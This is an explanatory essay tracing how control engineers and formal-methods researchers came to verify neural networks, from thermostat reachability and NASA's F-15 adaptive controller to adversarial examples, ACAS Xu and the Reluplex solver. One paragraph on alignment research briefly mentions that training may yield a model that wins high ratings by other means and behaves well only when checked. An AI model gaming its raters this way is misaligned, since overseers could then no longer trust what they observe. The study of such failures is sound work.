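# How control and formal methods communities came to study neural network safety

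## What do control engineers and formal methods researchers do, and why did neural networks trouble them?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that training adjusts to fit example data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. From the 1990s on, engineers tried neural networks in flight controllers, and later in collision avoidance, driving and robotics. These systems usually need official approval before use, and approval depends on evidence that they behave as their designers intend.

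Control engineers design the devices that steer physical machines, and they prove that the machines stay stable. Formal methods researchers use mathematical techniques to prove that a system, most often software or a chip, meets a precisely stated requirement. Both groups had long dealt with designs that a person had worked out and could explain, but a trained neural network has no such design.

### A thermostat and a room

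A heated room is a simple example of most of what control engineers deal with. The room is the physical system, the thermostat is the controller, and the controller acts through the heater. The thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off, which affects the next temperature it reads. This is a closed loop, in which a controller's output changes the physical system whose state the controller then reads.

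A timer that ran the heater for twenty minutes in every hour would need no feedback loop, but it would control the temperature badly because nobody knows in advance how cold the day will be or who will open a window. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give the similar example of cruise control, where the right throttle setting depends on hills, wind and the number of passengers. Feedback lets a controller adjust to conditions that nobody predicted. It also lets errors circulate, because a slightly wrong output changes the temperature, which becomes the next input. A controller can therefore look reasonable on every reading and still make the room swing between hot and cold.

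The thermostat and its room are also a hybrid system, one that mixes continuous motion (the temperature) with discrete switches (heater on, heater off). *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) describes a room that starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. With the heater off, the temperature x falls at a rate of 0.1x. With the heater on, it changes at a rate of 5 − 0.1x. The heater may come on once the temperature is below 19 and must come on by 18; it may go off above 21 and must go off by 22. The model leaves the exact switching moment open because real switches are imprecise. As a result, the room has infinitely many possible histories from a single starting point, and no series of test runs can cover them all.

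Reachability analysis covers all of them at once by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach. For the thermostat, this can be done by hand. At 18 degrees the heater must be on, so the temperature rises at 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 degrees per unit of time. At 22 degrees the heater must be off, so the temperature falls at 2.2 degrees per unit of time. A room that starts at 20 degrees therefore stays between 18 and 22, which proves that the pipes won't freeze.

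Henzinger calls reachability "a fundamental subtask" in checking safety requirements, because a safety requirement usually lists bad states that the system must never enter. For some classes of hybrid system, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the system can reach a given state. Researchers then compute a simpler, larger set that contains every reachable state. If this set includes no bad states, the system cannot enter one. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach the bad states in the set.

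The thermostat argument required checking only that the temperature moves inward at the edges of the band, without tracing a temperature curve. Control theorists generalize this method with certificates, mathematical objects whose validity implies that a system is stable or safe. A barrier function is a certificate that draws a boundary between safe and unsafe states which the system cannot cross. A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability, a quantity that keeps shrinking as the system settles, much as friction drains the energy of a pendulum. Engineers can also build the boundary into the machine as a safety filter, a component that overrides a controller's action when the action would make safety impossible to maintain. A crude example is a cut-out that turns the heater off at 22 degrees, whatever the thermostat commands.

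### Model, specification, proof

The thermostat example was a small piece of formal verification. It had a model (the two rates and the switching rules), a specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must not do), and a proof that every behaviour of the model satisfies the specification. The proof holds only for the model, so if the real room loses heat twice as fast as the model assumes, someone has to redo the work.

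Such reasoning can find safe values for a design parameter as well as answer yes-or-no questions. In another of Henzinger's examples, a train approaching a railway crossing at up to 50 metres per second sends a signal when it is 1,000 metres away. A controller takes up to u seconds to react, and the gate then comes down from 90 degrees at 9 degrees per second. The gate must be shut whenever the train is within 10 metres. The fastest train covers the 990 metres before that point in 19.8 seconds, and the gate takes 10 seconds to close, so any value of u below 9.8 is safe.

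Larger problems need a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that a system meets its specification or to find a counterexample, which is a concrete input on which the system violates it. Researchers judge verifiers mainly by soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answered "don't know" to everything would be sound.

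Formal methods researchers present this work at conferences such as CAV (Computer Aided Verification) and TACAS (Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems), while control engineers go to CDC (the Conference on Decision and Control). Neither field's theories fully covered the thermostat, since computer scientists had theories of switches and control engineers had theories of continuous motion. According to a University of Verona lecture, the two fields' common study of such hybrid systems dates to the 1990s. Hybrid systems research has its own conference, HSCC (Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control).

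### A network in seven numbers

Suppose a manufacturer trains a small network to set the speed of the fan that moves air through the same room. The input x is the number of degrees by which the room is above its target of 20, so it lies between −2 and 2. The network has two hidden units, and each is a ReLU, the common network unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Training has produced this formula for the fan speed y:

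y = 1 + max(0, 3x) + max(0, −2x)

Seven numbers define the network: input weights of 3 and −2, two hidden biases of 0, two output weights of 1, and an output bias of 1. When the room is one degree too warm, the hidden units output 3 and 0, and the fan runs at speed 4. When it is one degree too cold, they output 0 and 2, and the fan runs at speed 3.

Suppose the specification is that the speed never exceeds 8. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of the problem. A precondition limits the inputs (here, x between −2 and 2) and a postcondition limits the outputs (y at most 8). The verifier must either show that every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition, or produce a counterexample.

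Bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates upper and lower limits for each layer of a network in turn, ending with the output. With x between −2 and 2, the first hidden unit lies between 0 and 6 and the second between 0 and 4. Combining these ranges gives a speed between 1 and 11, which doesn't settle whether the speed can exceed 8. The bound is loose because the calculation allows both units to peak together, which would require the room to be too warm and too cold at once.

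When bounds cannot settle a problem, branch and bound splits it into smaller cases and bounds each one. If x is between 0 and 2, the second unit is off and the speed is at most 7. If x is between −2 and 0, the first unit is off and the speed is at most 5. Both are below the limit of 8, so the proof is complete. If the limit were 6, the input x = 2 would be a counterexample, because the fan runs at 7 there.

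Bound propagation by itself is sound but incomplete. Adding splitting makes it complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic, because each unit is either on or off, and fixing which units are on reduces the whole network to a linear formula. But there can be too many on/off patterns to check one by one. Two units have at most four patterns, twenty have up to about a million, and practical networks have thousands of units or far more. Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that verifiers may reason about real numbers while the network itself runs on rounded ones, so a proof can apply to a slightly idealised version of the program. Even a perfect proof about the fan network doesn't establish how the room will respond with that fan in the loop.

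It was easy to say what counts as correct for the fan, but it is harder for a camera because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, observe that a requirement such as good performance in all weathers is difficult or impossible to state formally. Researchers have therefore relied on local robustness, which needs no such formula. A network is locally robust at a given input if small changes to that input do not change its answer. When the output is a number, Cordeiro and colleagues use two small constants, ε and δ, and require that f(x') lie within δ of f(x) whenever an input x' lies within ε of x. The fan network satisfies this at x = 1 with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3.

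Local robustness guarantees only that a network's classification stays the same for inputs close to one particular input. If the network misclassifies a photograph, a proof of local robustness around it shows that the network misclassifies slightly altered copies in the same way.

### Lines of code and weights

Aviation already had a way of judging software, based mostly on documents, reviews and tests. The central standard is DO-178C, published in 2011. A safety assessment first gives each piece of software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes what the level requires. For critical software, developers write high-level requirements and refine them into low-level ones, detailed enough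 for a programmer to write the code without further information. They then trace every line of code back to a requirement and every requirement forward to code.

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) gives the example of a trace that is just a comment, typed by an engineer above a function, with the number of a requirement. The comment proves nothing, but trying to write it exposes mistakes. Code that matches no requirement may do something nobody wanted, and a requirement with no matching code has often been forgotten.

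The fan's code multiplies, compares with zero and adds, and the same code would behave quite differently with other weights. As Aravantinos and Diehl note, training changes only values in memory, not the code. The fan speeds up in a warm room because of the number 3, which appears in no requirement. An engineer could still make up a justification for each of the fan's seven numbers, but could not hope to do so for millions.

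Aravantinos and Diehl also give a deeper reason than unreadable weights for why networks are hard to trace to requirements. If engineers could break a task down into low-level requirements, they could program the pieces by hand. They turn to networks where that has failed, above all in computer vision. Gariel and colleagues, who worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, compare a radar with a camera. Engineers can model every step of a radar's detection from physics upward, but for a camera they train a network and measure statistically how well it does. If Aravantinos and Diehl are right, better tools for reading weights would solve only part of the problem, because the low-level requirements needed for tracing don't exist.

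Testing poses a related problem. DO-178C requires developers of critical software to measure how much of the code's structure their tests exercise, because untested code may hide an unintended function. Nearly all of a neural network's code runs on every input, so high coverage is easy to achieve and gives an assessor almost no useful information. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% coverage, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer criticize the measure on the same grounds from within the aircraft industry in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

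The US aviation regulator, the FAA, agrees with this diagnosis in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The FAA says that in traditional engineering, a designer can justify each lower-level requirement by the one above it, but when the implementation is learned, "those links are broken".

Gariel and colleagues point out that a neural network is an ordinary mathematical function once training is over, the weights are frozen and the code is deterministic. The fan network, for example, always gives 4 for an input of 1. Descriptions of the problem as unpredictability therefore need some care. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European report that describes the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning as statistical, which seems right. But the paper also treats trained networks as systems that need not give the same output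 for the same input, which is mistaken for the networks in question. Formal verification was possible because anyone can calculate what the 3 in the fan network does, even though nobody can say which requirement it came from.

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can still be certified under the existing standard at level D, the second lowest, because the rules on low-level requirements do not apply there. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance for a small level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. For more critical functions, some engineers proposed tracing other things. Aravantinos and Diehl would link each training image to a part of the operating conditions, such as "roundabout" or "one-way street". Gariel and colleagues would keep versioned records of data, code and weights, with a separate dataset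 for the final test. Such records show where a network came from and how it performed on a sample of inputs, but not what it will do on inputs between those sampled.

### Learning-enabled components

Engineers commonly use the term "learning-enabled component" for any part of an engineered system whose behaviour was learned from data. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme description from DARPA, the US military's research agency, defines it as a component whose behaviour depends on "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a "learning process" while operating in a dynamic and unstructured environment. The agency deliberately made the definition broad enough to include image classifiers, controllers trained by trial and error, and algorithms that learn how a vehicle responds.

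The "updates" in that definition may stop before a system enters service or continue during use. DARPA notes that existing assurance methods assume they stop. A proof about the fan is of little use if the 3 may later change to a 5. The FAA therefore separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, making it impossible to approve each version. Gariel and colleagues and Dmitriev and colleagues consider only fixed networks.

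Alignment research developed outside these fields, mostly among people concerned with much more general AI systems. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, especially when a system's aims are learned and cannot be read directly from it. Today they typically study large language models, or agents built on them, which developers have trained on text and then on ratings of their answers. This training may produce a system that does what the raters wanted or one that has learned to get high ratings by other means, and the two can behave alike whenever someone is checking. Researchers study how to tell them apart and how to train the system people wanted, by testing models in contrived situations, examining their internal workings and changing the training. They often start from an intention that nobody has managed to write down, whereas a control engineer can usually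 start from a written requirement, such as keeping a temperature between 18 and 22 degrees.

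## Who studied the safety of neural networks before deep learning?

Control engineers took up neural networks around 1990 because they wanted to control machines whose equations they did not know. They already had adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings during operation, for linear systems, where doubling the input doubles the effect. They also had proofs that these adjustments would not make a linear system unstable. They had no such general theory for nonlinear systems and mostly had to prove stability one system at a time.

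### Controllers that learn while they run

Narendra and Parthasarathy (1990), in *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks*, proposed that a network should learn the unknown part. In one of their examples, the system's next output is f + u, where f is an unknown function of the last two outputs and u is the controller's command. The engineer wants the output y to behave like a reference model, an imaginary system with good manners, whose next output is 0.6 times the current one plus 0.2 times the previous one plus a signal r. An engineer who knew f could simply cancel it:

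u(k) = −f + 0.6y(k) + 0.2y(k−1) + r(k)

The gap e between actual and desired output would then follow e(k+1) = 0.6e(k) + 0.2e(k−1), so it would shrink to zero from any starting point. Because f is unknown, a network estimates it, and the error in that estimate enters the loop at every step.

The tests were all computer simulations, and most went well. But when the network and controller started together and updated only every tenth step, the output grew without limit. In another example, the output followed the reference model closely, but the command producing it grew without limit, beyond what any real motor could supply.

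Narendra and Parthasarathy explicitly assumed that the system's output stays bounded for the inputs considered, that a command takes effect at the very next step, and that an ever-growing command cannot leave the output unchanged. The runaway command came from a system that violates the last assumption. They added that few methods existed for checking such assumptions on nonlinear systems, and that their training method could itself cause instability if it took large steps. They called for learning rules with stability proofs, and the 1992 American Control Conference included a paper titled *Modelling, identification and stable adaptive control of continuous-time nonlinear dynamical systems*.

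The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function that combines the tracking error with the error in the network's weights. The theorist chooses the learning rule so that the function's value falls whenever it is large. Such proofs typically assume that, with some fixed set of weights, the network would closely approximate the unknown function over a bounded range of states, and that the system stays within that range. It is hard to see how an engineer could check these assumptions for damage an aircraft hasn't yet suffered. The proof also shows only that the errors and weights stay bounded. The bound may be unacceptably large, and the weights may never settle.

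### A neural network in an F-15

NASA wanted controllers that could help pilots land damaged aircraft. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) counts at least ten aircraft that had major flight control failures over the previous thirty years, with more than 1,100 deaths. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System flew on a heavily modified F-15 with canards, an extra pair of small wings ahead of the main ones.

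The first version, flown in 1999, used a network with fixed weights to supply the controller with aerodynamic coefficients, such as how strongly the nose pitches when the angle of the oncoming air changes. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that the team had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, while the aircraft had round ones. The team discovered this only after the 1999 flights, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. A proof that the network reproduced its training data would not have revealed the mistake.

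When the programme resumed in 2001, the team left the error in to test a second network that learned in flight. In 2003 flights, engineers recorded this network's corrections without passing them to the controller. Two runs of the same manoeuvre gave nearly equal estimates for one pitch coefficient, both differing from the fixed network's value by more than 50%. The simulator matched the real aircraft better once it included the corrections.

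In 2006 NASA let networks act on the controls. A conventional controller computed commands from a simplified model of the aircraft, and three networks added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, show how small these networks were. Each was just a weighted sum of its inputs, with 7 weights for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw. Eighty times a second, the software changed the weights W by

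ΔW = −G(U·B + L·|U|·W)·Δt

where U measures the current error, B holds the network's inputs and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weights back towards zero, and so keeps them from growing indefinitely. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, cite a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded.

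Besides relying on the proof, the engineers capped the networks' weights and added dead zones so that the networks ignored small errors. The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, so the engineers worried most about a fault that would slam a control surface to one side and hold it there. The first safeguard against this switched the networks off when the aircraft exceeded preset limits. In a test of such a fault, it switched them off at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

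Its replacement, the floating limiter, monitored the network's command instead of the aircraft's motion. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes a window that slowly follows the command. The network could act at full speed inside the window. If its command moved too fast and reached the window's edge, the limiter slowed the command down, and if the command stayed at the edge, the aircraft returned to its conventional controller. With this limiter, the same fault peaked at about 2.3 g. Handing control from a learned controller to a trusted one later became a research subject of its own.

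### What the flights showed

The team imitated damage by freezing the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick then made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10, where a rating below 4 was good. The table gives their ratings for holding position precisely. Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately when the networks were on.

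| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its normal position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll |

Pilot B's two 7s came from a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and amplify each other. A proof that treats the pilot's commands as an external input would not account for this feedback loop.

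Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation by putting the weights recorded in flight into a linear model. The largest contributor was a pitch-network weight that fed roll commands into pitch. In the model, changing one roll weight from −0.15 to −0.5 restored a normal response. That roll weight had not changed in flight because the dead zone discarded every roll error during the task, even those from the oscillation. Engineers could diagnose the problem because the system had 23 weights and they knew what each one did.

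The pilots were also learning, which made the comparison less reliable. Pilot A gave the frozen stabilator without the networks a 5 at first, then gave the same failure a 3 on a later flight. Bomben and colleagues also concede that the system needed a great deal of tuning, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". That seems to me the most damaging result of the programme, more so than the oscillation, because the network was there to handle unforeseen failures.

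Later flights went better. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that when the team made the aircraft less stable in pitch, the networks restored some of the lost stability margin, though the weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring.

### Checklists and safety arguments

Because of the F-15 work, NASA had to decide how to check a neural network before flight. Mackall and colleagues wrote a guide that deals mainly with networks whose weights are fixed. Engineers were to test the network on data kept out of training, where the error could be no more than 15% in any coefficient and had to average below 5%. They were also to vary the inputs in small steps and look for unexpected jumps between the training points. For networks that learn in flight, the guide mostly refers to research then under way.

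Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, a paper for the optical engineering society SPIE, argued that testing on data similar to the training data was enough for most networks but not for safety-critical ones, such as reactor controllers or NASA's flight controllers and autonomous mission software. No standard existed for such systems, so NASA hired the Institute for Scientific Research in West Virginia to write a comprehensive guide. As a first step, Taylor's book *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* collected promising techniques. The guide, *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (2007), by Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, drew on more than five years of research and supplemented an existing IEEE standard for checking software. The field was so small that the same institute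 had also programmed the F-15's networks.

In Britain, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York worked on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They proposed that a safety case for a neural network should show that the network has learned the intended function, behaves predictably and repeatably, tolerates faulty inputs and never produces a hazardous output. Tests can support the first three claims but cannot prove the last, because it covers every possible input.

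### The first proof tool

Pulina and Tacchella set out to prove a claim of that last kind in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, presented at CAV in 2010. They believed their work was the first formal verification of its sort. Their network, which had three hidden units and 25 adjustable numbers, predicted the position of a robot arm's hand along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the specification required every prediction to stay within that range.

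Each hidden unit applied the logistic function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^−r), rather than a ReLU. This function is a smooth S-shaped curve, and no algorithm can settle every question about formulas with such functions. Pulina and Tacchella therefore replaced the curve with a row of boxes. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so over a step of width p it rises by at most p/4 and fits in a box p wide and p/4 high. They started with p = 0.5, which makes each box 0.125 high.

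The boxes turned the network into a set of linear constraints joined by "and" and "or", which an existing solver, HySAT, could handle. If HySAT found no way for the boxed network to leave the permitted range, the real network couldn't leave it either, so the method was sound. If HySAT found a way, the tool ran the real network on an input from the middle of the region it found. If the real network also left the permitted range, the search ended. Otherwise the counterexample was spurious, caused by the loose boxes, and the tool divided p by 1.1 and tried again.

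The network failed its specification. The tool found violations of limits of 0.35 and 0.55 metres, then proved a limit of 0.575 metres after eleven rounds and about six seconds. Ordinary testing had given little warning of such failures. In cross-validation, the typical error was 2.4 centimetres and the largest was 12.3 centimetres, but the solver found an input for which the network placed the hand at 0.484 metres when it was at 0.17 metres, an error of 31 centimetres.

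Pulina and Tacchella then used these inputs to repair the network. They added one spurious counterexample to the training data, with the correct position from a simulator, and could prove a limit of 0.4 metres for the retrained network. Adding a second lowered the limit to 0.355 metres. Adding random inputs instead helped much less. But they warned that a limit that held before retraining may no longer hold afterward, so each new network needs its own proof.

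### Why the field stayed small

Six years later, the blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) described a search for recent work on verifying neural networks. The first relevant paper found was Pulina and Tacchella's. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats their paper as the start of the field.

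One explanation is that there were few safety-critical networks to verify. Pulina and Tacchella say that, with some exceptions, networks were used only in systems with the lowest safety requirements, but they attribute this mainly to the lack of ways to assure the networks' safety. If they are right, the lack of safety-critical networks and the lack of assurance methods prolonged each other. NASA did have networks in a safety-critical role, but the ones it had in 2006 kept learning in flight, so proofs about fixed weights did not apply to them.

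There is more direct evidence that the solvers were weak. On a network with three hidden units, HySAT took 0.13 seconds to check an easy limit of 0.65 metres with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Starting with coarse boxes avoided most of that time here, but it did not show that the method could handle hundreds of units.

Lack of money is harder to establish as a cause. NASA paid for years of flight tests and guidance, although Bomben and colleagues mention limited resources as one reason for dropping supersonic flight from the tests. The money went mostly into flying, testing and writing procedures, and little of it seems to have reached people who build solvers. The solver problem became easier partly because networks changed. A ReLU is exactly linear on either side of zero, so a solver doesn't need boxes to approximate it. Reluplex, a solver published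 in 2017, was built to exploit this.

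## How did neural network verification become a research field?

Two developments after 2013 brought formal methods researchers back to neural networks. Machine learning researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make an accurate network misclassify it, which made robustness to such changes a property worth checking. Aviation engineers then used neural networks to compress the decision table of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and those networks were small enough to check.

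### Adversarial examples

If a network recognises a photograph correctly, one would expect it to recognise a copy that looks identical to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, went looking for exceptions. They took an image x, with each pixel scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l. They then searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r the label l. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised

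c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is small when the network favours label l, and c sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on given images. This search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

They called the altered images adversarial examples and found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of photographs, the changes were almost invisible, yet AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

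Testing with random noise would not have revealed these failures. On images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial examples made for one digit network also fooled a smaller one 20% of the time, so the failures were not quirks of a single training run.

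In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to neural networks' mostly linear behaviour. This is plausible because small changes to many inputs can add up in a linear unit. If a unit sums 784 pixels with weights of 1 or −1, changing each pixel by only 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum raises it by 7.84, whereas random changes would largely cancel out. Their explanation also led to a much faster way of generating adversarial examples.

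Fast attacks are good at finding failures, but a failed attack is weak evidence that none exist. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues ran several attacks on the same 500 digit images. The fast method at its weakest setting fooled the network on 17.5% of them, while another attack, which changed fewer pixels by larger amounts, succeeded on at least 92%. Showing that no adversarial example exists near an image requires a proof of local robustness, which verifiers are designed to provide.

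### A table too big for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its designers modelled encounters probabilistically and used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score every advisory in every situation.

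Seven numbers define a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The full table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers removed some situations where the scores varied smoothly, which left 120 million situations with five scores each. These 600 million numbers still took up more than 2 GB.

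Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so they wanted a collision avoidance system that would run on older hardware. A modern computer can easily hold 2 GB, but for the older hardware a size below 120 MB would be small enough.

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a single ReLU network to imitate the table. The network had about 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. The main difficulty was that the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. The team therefore penalised errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. This raised the network's agreement with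 the table on turning advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%.

The network did slightly better than the table it imitated. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network, compared with 1.55 in 10,000 with the table, possibly because the network's output varies smoothly between the table's grid points. But the network took about 100 times as long as the table to produce an answer.

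*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the faster version that followed. Engineers picked nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation, combined them with the five possible previous advisories, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs, and all 45 together take up less than 3 MB.

Kyle Julian and colleagues had warned of "significant certification concerns". Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces outputs for the infinitely many inputs between those entries. Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who had worked on the compression at Stanford, joined their Stanford colleagues Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill to verify the networks.

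They could write specifications because the inputs were physical quantities rather than pixels. One of their ten properties says that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not output "clear of conflict". The best advisory is the one with the lowest score s, so the formula is:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
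then s_clear > min(s_weak left, s_weak right, s_strong left, s_strong right)

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ and ψ are the intruder's direction and heading in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading, and the speeds are in feet per second. At these speeds the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in under a second. Even a strong turn would change the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. A proof of this property shows that the network detects the emergency, but not that its advisory would prevent a collision.

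### Why 300 units can mean 2^300 cases

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the difficulty of proving such a property. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, gives each unit a range from 0 to 1, so its upper bound on y is 2. As with the fan network, the bound is loose because the units are never both on. Splitting on the sign of x leaves y = x in one case and y = −x in the other, so the true maximum is 1.

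In larger networks, linear programming can check each pattern of ReLUs that are on or off. It finds values that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, or shows that none exist. The obvious way to verify the whole network is to solve one linear program per pattern, but 300 ReLUs could have 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

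Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof builds logic out of ReLUs. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, then

1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. By combining such pieces, anyone can turn a standard kind of logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network's output. A verifier can still be fast on the networks people care about, but it cannot count on being fast on all of them.

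### Reluplex

Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It extends simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programming, and looks for a counterexample to the property. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may violate some upper and lower limits. It then moves one variable at a time back within its limits, adjusting others to keep the equations true. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable can change to bring it back, there is no solution.

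Reluplex handles ReLUs similarly. It represents each one by two variables, an input and an output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from max(0, input).

Suppose we ask whether y can reach 0.5 in the two-unit network. All the variables start at 0, so the solver raises y to 0.5. To keep the equations true, it also raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible for a ReLU, so the solver raises the input to 0.5. This makes x equal to 0.5 and the second unit's input −0.5. The second unit's output is still 0, which is correct for a negative input, so the solver has found a solution without any splitting.

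Katz and colleagues demonstrate Reluplex on the same small network. They say the network's output equals its input, but their equations give the input's absolute value. This slip is harmless because they consider only inputs between 0 and 1.

Now suppose we ask whether y can reach 1.5. The repairs never succeed, because they keep pushing x outside its range. After five repairs to the same ReLU, the solver splits on it. Neither case allows y to exceed 1, so there is no solution. Splitting on one ReLU also settled the other here. Similarly, in the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest.

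The team first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight easy problems, each with a four-hour limit. Among general-purpose logic solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds.

The ten ACAS Xu properties were much harder. The table gives the results, with the total time for the cases that Reluplex settled.

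| Property | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
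| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder at least 12,000 feet away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

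The 171 checks gave 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. Most of the counterexamples came from a mistake in the specification, in property 2, rather than in the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep rating "clear of conflict" badly even when the intruder is far away. This behavior turned out to be acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real disagreement between a network and the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

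Reluplex could also prove local robustness. For one input, it found an adversarial example within 0.05 but proved there was none within 0.025. The team also tried to prove robustness around all inputs at once by comparing two copies of the network on slightly different inputs. This doubled the number of ReLUs and worked only for small networks.

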